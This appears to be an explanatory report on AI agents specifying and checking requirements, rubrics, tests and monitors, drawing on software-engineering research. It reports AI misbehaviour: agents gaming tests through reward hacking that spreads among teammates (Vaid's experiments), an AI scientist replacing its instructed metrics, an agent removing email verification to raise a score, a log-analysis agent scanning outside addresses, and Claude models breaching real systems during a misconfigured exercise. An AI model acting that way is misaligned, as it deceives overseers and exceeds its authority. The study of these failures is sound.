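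Rubrics, the lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade work, are harder to check because few tasks have a definite right answer. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used a customer-service simulation that records whether the agent completed the request. An AI system revised a rubric repeatedly until a judge using it agreed better with those records. The judge then passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% under a generic rubric. That difference is only three attempts, and both judges ran on the same small model. The system revising the rubric also had known outcomes to work from, which an agent inventing its own criteria would not have.

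Leaving out criteria can change the result even if the remaining ones are sound. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports with questions drawn from expert reports. Using only the questions that a single expert report supported put a different agent first on 50% of tasks, and removing the same number of questions at random did so on 45%. An agent that writes a short but reasonable rubric could therefore pick a different winner than it would with a fuller one, even if it favours no candidate.

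| Criterion | Source | How often it went wrong | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results in AI-written tests | *Nexus* | 80% to 91% of incorrect tests, on six benchmarks | Inspection by hand |
| Tests written from faulty code | *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* | Missed about 86% of faults, up from 75% | Detection of faults in benchmark programs |
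| Rubric revised by AI | Quinn and colleagues | Passed 11.5% of failed attempts | The simulation's record of success |
| Agent's claim of progress | Park and Choi | 56% of changes did not help | Simulated signups |

These figures can't be compared directly with the rough baseline of three faulty tasks in ten for professionally built coding benchmarks. The baseline counts tasks with a serious fault, while these figures count missed faults, wrong verdicts or the causes of errors already found. Human-written tests also have large gaps. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites research on mature test suites in which the share of code the tests ran was up to 51 percentage points higher than the share they checked. So it is unclear whether agents write worse tests than people do. There is better evidence that the mistakes in agents' tests are correlated with mistakes in the work those tests are supposed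 to check.

### Competence and authority

Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents will never be entitled to decide what people want, even though better agents should write better criteria. In their view, only people with the authority to do so can resolve an ambiguity, choose between competing demands or judge a surprising result. Their example is a storage agent that has learned how deletion normally works. More examples of ordinary deletion would not show whether files deleted after a backup was made should stay deleted when someone restores it, because one customer may want the files gone for privacy while another may be relying on the backup to undo mistakes.

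One reply is that agents may come to state people's intent more completely than people do. People often do this poorly, judging by the faulty benchmarks and the requirements that spacecraft teams were still discovering after launch. Agents have also shown some ability to notice omissions. The CRUX subagents noticed gaps in the evidence that human experts later raised, and Amazon's agent noticed without being asked that the recommendation system was leaving out most of the books. Krentsel and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They want agents to look for omissions and spell out rival interpretations, then bring both to people to decide.

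Separating competence from authority resolves much of the disagreement. Competence is the ability to work out what people want and write it down accurately, while authority is the standing to make that statement binding. A solicitor can usually draft a will better than the client can, but the will has no force until the client signs it.

Krentsel and colleagues could be wrong about how competent agents will become, which is an empirical question. They expect the remaining gaps to involve rare conditions and knowledge specific to one organisation, but an agent that could read a company's contracts, complaints and internal messages might learn much of that knowledge. Their claim about authority would still hold, because it does not depend on agents being bad at the job, and so it is not evidence that they are.

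People could lose something by letting an agent decide even if it could predict their decisions almost perfectly, partly because there is sometimes nothing yet to predict. A customer who has never thought about backups may have no settled intent about them, so an agent that picks an answer makes the choice for the customer. This argument is most convincing for new and consequential choices, and much weaker for repeated, routine ones such as standard refunds.

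Krentsel and colleagues do not ask for human review of every step and would let people delegate routine decisions within set limits. For example, a shop might let an agent approve refunds below $100 and send larger ones to a manager. The agent's authority over small refunds would come from the shop's decision, though the shop would be unwise to make that decision without evidence that the agent is competent. A person's approval also doesn't by itself guarantee that a specification is right. If programmers are poor and overconfident judges of a specification, their signature only shows who is responsible for it.

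The distinction also helps sort the failures above. The word count in the personas trial was a failure of competence, because the researchers had left the choice of measure to the agent. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded its authority when it replaced the metrics in its instructions, and this would be true even if its own metrics had been better. The TabPFN agent's case is mixed. A good researcher might also decide that the detector was impossible, but would normally tell whoever had asked for it before writing a different paper.

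In Park and Choi's signup experiment, the agent at one point removed the step in which users confirm their email address. The simulator counted more signups, so the change was an improvement by that measure. The stronger AI model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. Greater competence could not settle whether the change was an improvement, because that depends on whether the site's owner wants unverified accounts, and nobody had asked the owner.

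## Checking requirements before work begins

The website's owner could have settled the question of unverified accounts in a minute if anyone had asked before the agent started work. Engineers have several methods for getting such answers early. They use some to find faults in existing requirements and others to help people work out what the requirements should be.

| Practice | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
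|---|---|---|---|
| Structured inspection | A written requirements document | Each reviewer searches for particular kinds of fault | A list of faults |
| Consistency checking | Requirements written as formal tables | A program looks for missing cases and contradictions | The rows or cases at fault |
| Hazard analysis (STPA) | The losses to avoid, and a diagram of what controls what | Analysts work out when each command would be dangerous and what could lead to it | Constraints the design must satisfy |
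| Prototyping | A rough idea | Users try a cheap early version | Corrections to the idea |
| Clarifying questions | A request with more than one reading | The agent asks which reading is right | An answer to add to R |

### Reading a document for faults

In an inspection, several people read the requirements separately and then usually meet to combine their lists of faults. Porter, Votta and Basili tested whether the way inspectors read affects which faults they find (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995). They put 48 graduate students into teams of three to inspect two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, 1998).

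Reviewers using the "ad hoc" method had only a list of fault types. Others also had a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the "scenario" method, each team member followed a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The averages below are calculated from each team's published result.

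| Method | Known faults found by student teams | Known faults found by professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenario | 51% | 38% |

Porter and Votta describe the professionals' gain as a rise from 21% to 38%, but the 21% pools the ad hoc and checklist results. Against ad hoc reading alone, the rise is from 25% to 38%, and the 38% comes from four scenario inspections by three teams. The scenario readers did well even though their procedures addressed only about half the faults the checklist covered.

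Other researchers have not consistently found this benefit. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original team's materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading*, combined the results of experiments on a related method, in which each reviewer takes a particular viewpoint, such as that of a user or tester. Teams using it did better than ad hoc readers but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias in those experiments.

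The finding that meetings do not improve fault detection has held up better. In Porter and Votta's experiment, the professionals' meetings turned up new faults equal to 5.0% of the known total but lost 6.7% that individual readers had already found. Colleagues may have talked some readers out of real faults, and other readers may have forgotten what they had seen. Lanubile and Visaggio also found no improvement from meetings. A team short of time could reasonably collect everyone's written notes and skip the meeting.

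All these percentages are shares of known faults. The experimenters had found 42 in one specification and 26 in the other, but these totals exclude any missing requirement that neither they nor the original writers had thought of. The professionals' 38% therefore probably overstates the share of all faults that they found.

People can inspect a requirement written by an agent in the same way, and AI reviewers can follow scenarios too. Giving each reviewer a different job makes sense because reviewers with identical instructions tend to look for the same problems, but the mixed replications are a reason not to expect too much from any particular reading method. Reviewers also need the material the agent worked from. If they have only the agent's summary, they will miss whatever it leaves out, however carefully they read.

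### Letting a program find missing cases

Programs can easily find some faults in requirements that are tedious for people to find. The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which US Navy researchers developed in the 1970s, records requirements in tables that a program can check. Suppose a reactor's safety system has three modes, for water pressure that is too low, acceptable or high. If the table for the coolant valve omits the acceptable mode, a coverage check reports the missing case. If one row opens the valve when pressure is low and another shuts it when an operator presses "Block", both rows apply when the operator presses "Block" at low pressure, and a disjointness check reports the conflict.

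Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, ran an automated consistency checker on the requirements for the flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. A team of computer scientists and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document. The checker flagged 19 problems in 36 tables of conditions. Seventeen were real, and all of those were missing cases. Nine arose because the tables left out one of the three values a variable could take, and three because a revision had added a fourth steering phase without updating every table.

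It makes sense that the reviewers had missed these, because a reader can find a missing case only by knowing every value a variable can take, and the document gave those values elsewhere or not at all. Conflicts between rows can be found from the table alone. The program also found 57 overlaps in three much larger tables with 700 rows in total, though a few of these probably involved events that could never happen. The whole analysis took 245 seconds of computing time.

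The reverse-thrust specification described earlier would pass both checks. It has two cases, wheel pulses on and wheel pulses off, and gives exactly one response to each. The false assumption is about wet runways, which the table doesn't mention. A consistency checker compares a specification with itself, so it cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of.

Agents can do much of the work of writing requirements in formal tables, so this practice takes less work than it did in 1996. They also introduce a new risk, because an agent told to clear every error the checker reports can do so by filling in missing cases with any plausible behaviour. A person should see the list of missing cases before the agent fills them in, because each one requires a decision about what the system should do.

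### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from what people want to prevent, so it can begin before there is a requirements document to inspect. It has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out in an introduction to the method:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what gives commands to what and what feedback comes back.
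3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.
4. Work out scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur.

In a later version, Thomas (2024) works through the example of a spacecraft lander much like Mars Polar Lander. The loss is a crash, and the unsafe control action is a command to disable the thrusters while the lander is still in the air. Vibration from the unfolding legs could produce a touchdown signal during the descent, which could cause the computer to register wrongly that the lander was on the ground and give that command. This leads to the constraint that the software must not treat a signal caused by the legs unfolding as a landing.

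That chain leads straight to the missing requirement, but Thomas wrote it long after the accident, and an analyst in 1998 might not have thought of leg vibration. The engineers who had seen the false signals in tests could have told the software team about them if the analysis had brought the two groups together.

STPA was designed for accidents in which no component breaks, while two older methods concentrate on failures. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and works out what would happen if it failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement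 triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as designed, but M contained the false assumption that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen.

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases where the analysts did not know an accident had happened, only STPA found its cause. Such blind trials would be the best answer to hindsight bias. But Leveson created the method, both authors promote it, and they give no figures for these comparisons in the handbook.

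*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more independent test. Twenty-one students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods. They found the three methods about equally easy to use, but STPA took longer, which conflicts with the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners. The experiment measured effectiveness by counting distinct requirements, and a longer list does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

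Beginners may also get stuck on STPA's last step and need a way to find gaps in their scenarios, which is partly why Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. STPA can prompt people to look for missing requirements, but it can't guarantee they will find them all.

In principle, the method suits AI agents well, though this conclusion comes from how the method works rather than from a trial with agents. An agent gives commands, receives feedback and can act on an inaccurate model of the world, so analysts can put it in the control structure like any other controller. They can also examine a metric by asking which of the agent's actions would both raise the score and cause a loss.

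### Prototypes and clarifying questions

After the automated checks, Heitmeyer and colleagues propose that people run the specification in a simulator to see whether it captures what customers intended. Prototypes serve the same purpose. A user who could not list every requirement for an order form may notice within seconds that a prototype order form has no space for a delivery note.

Krentsel and colleagues admit that when they asked for a key-value store, they didn't think to specify that it must store the values. A prototype might have exposed that omission, but only if somebody tried it with unpredictable data. Users react to what they see in a prototype, so they learn little about how the system handles untidy data or crashes from a demonstration that includes neither.

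Prototypes take very little work now that agents can build them, so an agent that proposes a requirement could also build two versions that interpret it differently and ask the user to choose. The agent can check a metric in a similar way, by showing people the five highest-scoring results and asking whether they would have picked the same five. If Amazon's team had done this, they would have seen clusters containing a single book.

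Asking a question takes even less time, if the agent recognises that it needs to. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it has misread a request, and building the wrong version would waste five hours. Asking would save 1.5 hours on average, so it is worth interrupting someone for ten minutes. If the chance is only 1%, asking would save three minutes on average, which is less than the interruption takes. But even a 1% chance justifies a question if the mistake could delete customer data.

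This calculation works only if the agent's estimate is about right. The traces described earlier, including those of 2026 models, suggest that agents sometimes fail to ask when they should. The traces don't show how often this happens, because that would require counting every occasion when a question was needed. They also don't show how much asking would have improved the work.

An experiment could measure the gain from asking questions by deleting a detail from a clear task and letting only some agents ask a person who knows it. This test would favour asking, since somebody already has the missing answer. Where people have no settled view, as with the deleted files in a backup, they have to make a decision before they can answer, which is useful but slower. Agents also cannot ask about an ambiguity they have not noticed.

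### Requirements that appear during evaluation

Teams that build AI agents seem to learn many of their requirements late. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States, each for 60 to 90 minutes. Most of the teams started from a vague need, built something, watched how it behaved and then revised their requirements.

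One team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that the agent not express confidence without grounds, and the product manager delayed the release. In another case, an agent assigned to analyse logs took its "analyst" persona too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. Understandably, nobody had thought to forbid this in advance. A practitioner proposed a hard rewrite of the agent's instructions.

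Lutz and Mikulski found that engineers on spacecraft projects were also still adding missing requirements during testing and flight. Cannavale and colleagues think this goes further with agents, because an agent may behave differently each time and teams can't specify its exact output. Teams instead describe acceptable behaviour and test for it, so the requirement gradually turns into a set of evaluation criteria. One interviewee thought defining requirements should be "synonymous with defining the evaluation criteria".

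That merges R with E. If the evaluation is the only statement of the requirement, nobody can use the requirement to check the evaluation. One interviewee's team started from test sets that a language model had often generated, so some of what the team accepted as good behaviour may have come from an AI model. In several of the teams, the client still had the final say.

Interviewees also disagreed about whether an agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, is a requirement or part of the implementation. Clients seldom review code, so a team that treats the prompt as code may never show them the document that defines what the agent should do. Cannavale and colleagues recommend reviewing prompts with stakeholders and keeping a record of each version.

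The study relies on interviews, and the researchers did not examine prompts or test sets. They recruited some participants through their own contacts and did not compare these teams with others that did more work on requirements at the start. One interviewee on a small, well-defined project said the first requirements were "pretty spot on", so some of the late discoveries on other projects may have come from hurried preparation. The researchers also expect the pattern to be weaker in heavily regulated industries.

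### Halving the number of open bug reports

An invented example shows how these practices work together. A company's software has 400 open bug reports. A maintenance agent proposes to halve that number within three months and asks for permission to start.

The target sounds sensible, so the first job is to look for ways to meet it that would defeat its purpose. The agent could:

- close every report that nobody has commented on for a year, whether or not the fault is still there
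- merge reports of different faults, or relabel faults as feature requests
- fix 200 spelling mistakes and leave the faults that destroy people's work
- switch off automatic crash reports, or make the reporting form so long that people give up
- hide error messages, or delete a feature that attracts many complaints.

Banning these actions outright would not work, because some of them are occasionally right. Merging true duplicates is useful, and deleting a feature that nobody uses may make sense.

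The next step is to identify the losses to rule out. Customers could lose data, a security flaw could stay open while the records show it as resolved, users could stop reporting faults, and a feature people depend on could break or disappear. In STPA's terms, "close this report" is a command, and it is unsafe when the fault still occurs. The agent might close a report because the person who filed it has not replied for 30 days, but that person may have given up on the product. The resulting constraint is that the agent must not treat silence as evidence of a repair.

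The proposal also depends on assumptions that people can check before any work starts.

| Assumption | A quick check |
|---|---|
| Each open report describes one real fault | Read a random sample |
| Fewer open reports means less trouble for users | Compare past report counts with calls to the support desk |
| Users will complain again if a fault comes back | Ask some people whose reports the company closed |
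| The severity labels are right | Have support staff relabel a sample without seeing the old labels |

Several people have to agree on the target because each has authority over a different part of it. Support staff know which faults hurt customers most. The security team decides which reports the agent may not close. The product manager decides whether any feature can go, and the developers have to agree to review the extra patches. One of them, probably the product manager, also needs the power to withdraw the target if it turns out badly.

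They might agree on this version. On the first day, the company saves a list of all 400 reports, and support and security staff mark the severe ones, of which there are 60. The agent succeeds if at least 45 of those 60 faults no longer occur after three months, when a tester who did not write the repair repeats the original steps on the released software. Three conditions apply:

- The rate of new severe reports per thousand active users must not rise.
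- The ways of reporting a fault must stay as they are.
- Deleting a feature needs the product manager's approval and does not count as a repair.

The agent can still tidy up duplicates and old reports, but this no longer counts toward the target. An agent that closed 180 inactive reports and fixed 20 spelling mistakes would have fully met the original target but would score 0 out of 60 on the new one.

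The new metric takes longer to measure, since reading 400 reports at three minutes each takes 20 hours. The agent could also fix a fault only for the exact steps in a report and leave the same fault elsewhere in the program. Nothing rewards it for finding faults that nobody has reported, and the target of 45 is a guess.

Reviewers can also miss errors if they read only the agent's proposal. Suppose the one-page proposal had stated that 180 reports were inactive and safe to close, when 12 of them described lost data. Five people could approve that page and all miss the data loss, because the page doesn't mention it. If one of them instead opened 30 of the 180 reports at random, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 12. The reviewer has to choose the sample, since an agent that overlooked those reports once might leave them out again.

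Even then, the group can discuss only what its members know or think to ask about. One customer's accounting department may have built its invoicing around a rounding error on the list of 60. The agent fixes the error, the tester confirms the fix, and the next month's invoices are wrong. The customer never reported the error because its accountants thought the software was working.

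## Independent checking and evidence from use

A check is useful if the checker tends to make different mistakes from the author or has information the author lacked. A sixth reviewer from inside the company would not have prevented the invoice problem. People often assume that a second programmer or AI model will make different mistakes, and researchers have been testing that assumption since the 1980s.

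### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming is a way to protect a system from coding mistakes. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson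 then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 127 tests.

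About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Several others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of only 0° or only 180°, although either is possible. Knight and Leveson do not blame any of the shared faults on the specification, S, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The faults arose when the programmers implemented it.

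Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found a second reason for the joint failures. Some programmers made apparently different mistakes that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases are awkward for several parts of the calculation. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* also found that both related and unrelated errors caused joint failures among 20 other programs.

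The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them as calling the student programmers' process "casual", the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and as saying that their own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered that they had found no evidence that those experiments tested for independence, and that the critics' latest specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers little room to differ. The strongest evidence in their favour is a replication in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

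Neither experiment shows that voting is useless. The students' versions failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while majority votes among three versions failed about 40 times. Given the versions' failure rates, the votes would have failed only about once if the versions had failed independently.

### The same experiment with AI agents

Agents have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. The student averages below come from the published failure counts and Knight and Leveson's reply.

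| Result over a million tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in groups of three. Voting within those groups cut the students' failures by a factor of about 17 and the agents' by a factor of only three, probably because the agents' mistakes were more alike. In 121 pairs of agent versions, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and 87 of those pairs came from different agent systems. The factor of three may not hold elsewhere, because these results come from one small problem and some of the 48 versions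 came from the same model working in another language.

Most of the agents' failures came from conditions involving the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification, but their fault analysis supports this only for a subtler problem with comparing angles. A requirement can be hard to implement without being wrong, and analysts who count hard requirements as wrong ones will overstate the share of failures that begin in requirements.

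Voting would not have helped if the specification had been wrong. All 48 agents worked from the same specification, S, so the programs that implemented it correctly would all have produced the same unwanted result.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking a second AI model to check the first is a much more common precaution than running three versions of a program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

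Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. The 38 models studied still shared more errors than expected. The excess was about half as large for the pairs with the least similar writing, as measured by file compression, as for the pairs with the most similar writing. Choosing a reviewer that writes differently may therefore help, but it is unlikely to eliminate shared errors.

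More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, both in the study by Kim and colleagues and in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). A strong reviewer can still be the best choice because it makes fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be ones that a strong author also makes.

A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on 11 difficult multiple-choice cases, and on nine of them most of the systems chose the same wrong option.

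*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were grading errors. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram, because they had made the same assumption about what was required. A second opinion has to catch this kind of mistake to help with requirements.

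Comparing models in pairs is also a risky way to judge how often a large group will all fail together. Suppose three models each miss half of all questions, and any two of them miss questions independently. All three could miss the same question a quarter of the time, or never, depending on how their failures overlap. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on those problems. Seventeen is about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted, though it is too few cases for a precise ratio.

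When AI models judge open-ended work, they also tend to favour work like their own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models. Judges supported answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judge's choice in 55% of comparisons, a bigger problem that is unrelated to family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight AI judges ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

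A team can measure how independent its reviewer is by planting known faults in some work and counting how many both the author and the reviewer miss. This shows how well the reviewer finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can become less independent during a job if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

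Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which labeled anything that passed the visible tests "accepted". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label mattered even without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. That instruction amounts to a success metric, and many agents followed it instead of the written rule.

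The 94% applies to one model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because in a different experiment that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this gave only partial protection. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labeled "rejected", 59 cheated anyway. They could still see code there that passed the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the record listed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was listed as accepted.

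Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no program could pass without cheating, which must have made cheating more attractive than it is in ordinary work. The habit also faded when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a shared message board. However, the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

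These results are a reason to have reviewers reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

### Independent teams and independent evidence

Space agencies organise software checking to keep it independent. NASA set up a centre in West Virginia for independent verification and validation (IV&V) in 1993, following recommendations made after the Challenger accident. Its analysts study the requirements, design, code and tests of critical missions. They check whether the software does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it should not, and how it responds to adverse conditions. The European Space Agency has a supplier separate from the developer do this work on the most critical software, and calls it independent software verification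 and validation.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and do not report to the developer's managers. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. A reviewing agent has none of these if the agent whose work it reviews starts it, briefs it and can overrule it.

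Showing that IV&V finds faults is easier than showing that it pays for itself. An agency can count the problems an independent team reports, but it can't easily tell which of them the developer would have found anyway. Agencies also send these teams to their most critical missions, so a simple comparison with other missions would be misleading. Some estimates of savings are based on what each fault found early would have cost to repair late, but the evidence that late repairs cost far more than early ones is mixed.

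Separate people also need separate evidence. The specialists who reviewed Mars Polar Lander's descent relied on the contractor's account of the software.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could detect particular faults in research done by AI systems, such as selecting results by their test scores. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were real, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

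Logs helped most with decisions that a paper doesn't have to mention, such as why the system picked certain datasets. Code helped more with faulty implementation. The auditor still got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of its behaviour, so auditors should rely more on the commands it ran and the files it changed. Even so, asking for the logs takes little effort and seems to do more good than having another reviewer read the same summary.

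### Release in stages

A complete log still cannot show whether M is true of the world. More reviewers don't help much with this either, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, if they all work from the same requirements and assumptions. They recommend exposing new software to the real world in four stages:

1. Run it in simulation and on recordings of past activity.
2. Give it a copy of live requests, without letting its output reach users.
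3. Release it to a small group of users.
4. Extend it gradually to everyone, with automatic health checks and a tested way to go back.

The third stage can make a new version look safer than it is. If 1,000 people use the version and it harms none of them, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or 3,000 people among a million users. A week's trial would also miss a fault that appears only when accountants close the books at the end of the month.

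No realistic trial is long enough to demonstrate the reliability required of systems that people's lives depend on. Knight and Leveson's reply gives the American aviation target for the most critical failures as no more than one per billion hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. Engineers therefore have to combine evidence from use with analysis of how the system could fail.

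### Monitors on assumptions

After release, a monitor can check whether an assumption in M remains true. In the lift example, a sensor could measure how far the car travels after the motor cuts out and alert an engineer when the distance reaches 9 inches instead of the assumed 8, well before anyone trips on a step. A monitor on R would raise the alarm only when the car was already stopping in the wrong place.

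A recent failure shows how simple such a monitor can be. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it to them, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A short program that tried to reach the internet before each run would have exposed the false assumption.

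Other failures are harder to monitor because the program still produces output, as in most of Prokop's incidents, so the monitor has to check whether that output is right. For the database that regenerated values instead of storing them, a monitor could keep a short fingerprint of each value a client writes and compare it with the fingerprint of the value the database later returns.

Agents can write monitors like these, but they may omit the same things from the monitors as from the specification. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want human operators to review the monitors and add measurements of their own. They also want each alarm to trigger a response that people chose in advance, such as halting the release or going back to the old version.

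### Revising the requirements after a failure

When something does go wrong, the quickest repair is usually to change the code. Krentsel and colleagues argue that the team should also repair whatever let the code through. They call the cycle of writing and testing the inner loop, and place a second loop around it with five steps. Here is how the company with the wrong invoices could follow them:

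1. **Preserve the evidence.** The company saves the wrong invoices, the software version and the customer's settings before anyone changes them.
2. **Find out what has to change.** The agent's repair, P, did what the bug report asked. The main fault is in M, which assumed that no customer relied on the error. R was also incomplete, because it did not require the company to warn customers before changing a calculation.
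3. **Revise it.** The company adds that requirement. It also extends E with a test that runs the old and new versions on a month of real invoices and lists every difference.
4. **Run the inner loop again.** The agent produces a new repair that lets customers keep the old rounding until they have updated their own systems.
5. **Release gradually.** Ten customers use the new version through the end of one month. If any total changes unexpectedly, the company goes back to the old version.

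If the company had only restored the old rounding, the next repair to a calculation could have caused the same trouble for somebody else. Spacecraft teams already work partly in this way. Lutz and Mikulski found new requirements arising after anomalies in flight. The separate practices are decades old, but Krentsel and colleagues propose the whole loop without a trial showing that it reduces failures in agents' work. They also consider how to turn the repair of one case into protection against similar ones an open problem.

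### Arguing that a system is safe enough

The second loop also maintains a written assurance argument, similar to the "safety cases" that some industries prepare for regulators. It sets out the evidence and assumptions behind the claim that a system will do what people want. The version Krentsel and colleagues propose also states who is responsible, what uses they have approved, and what findings would invalidate the claim. For the invoicing software, one such finding might be any unexplained difference in a customer's total.

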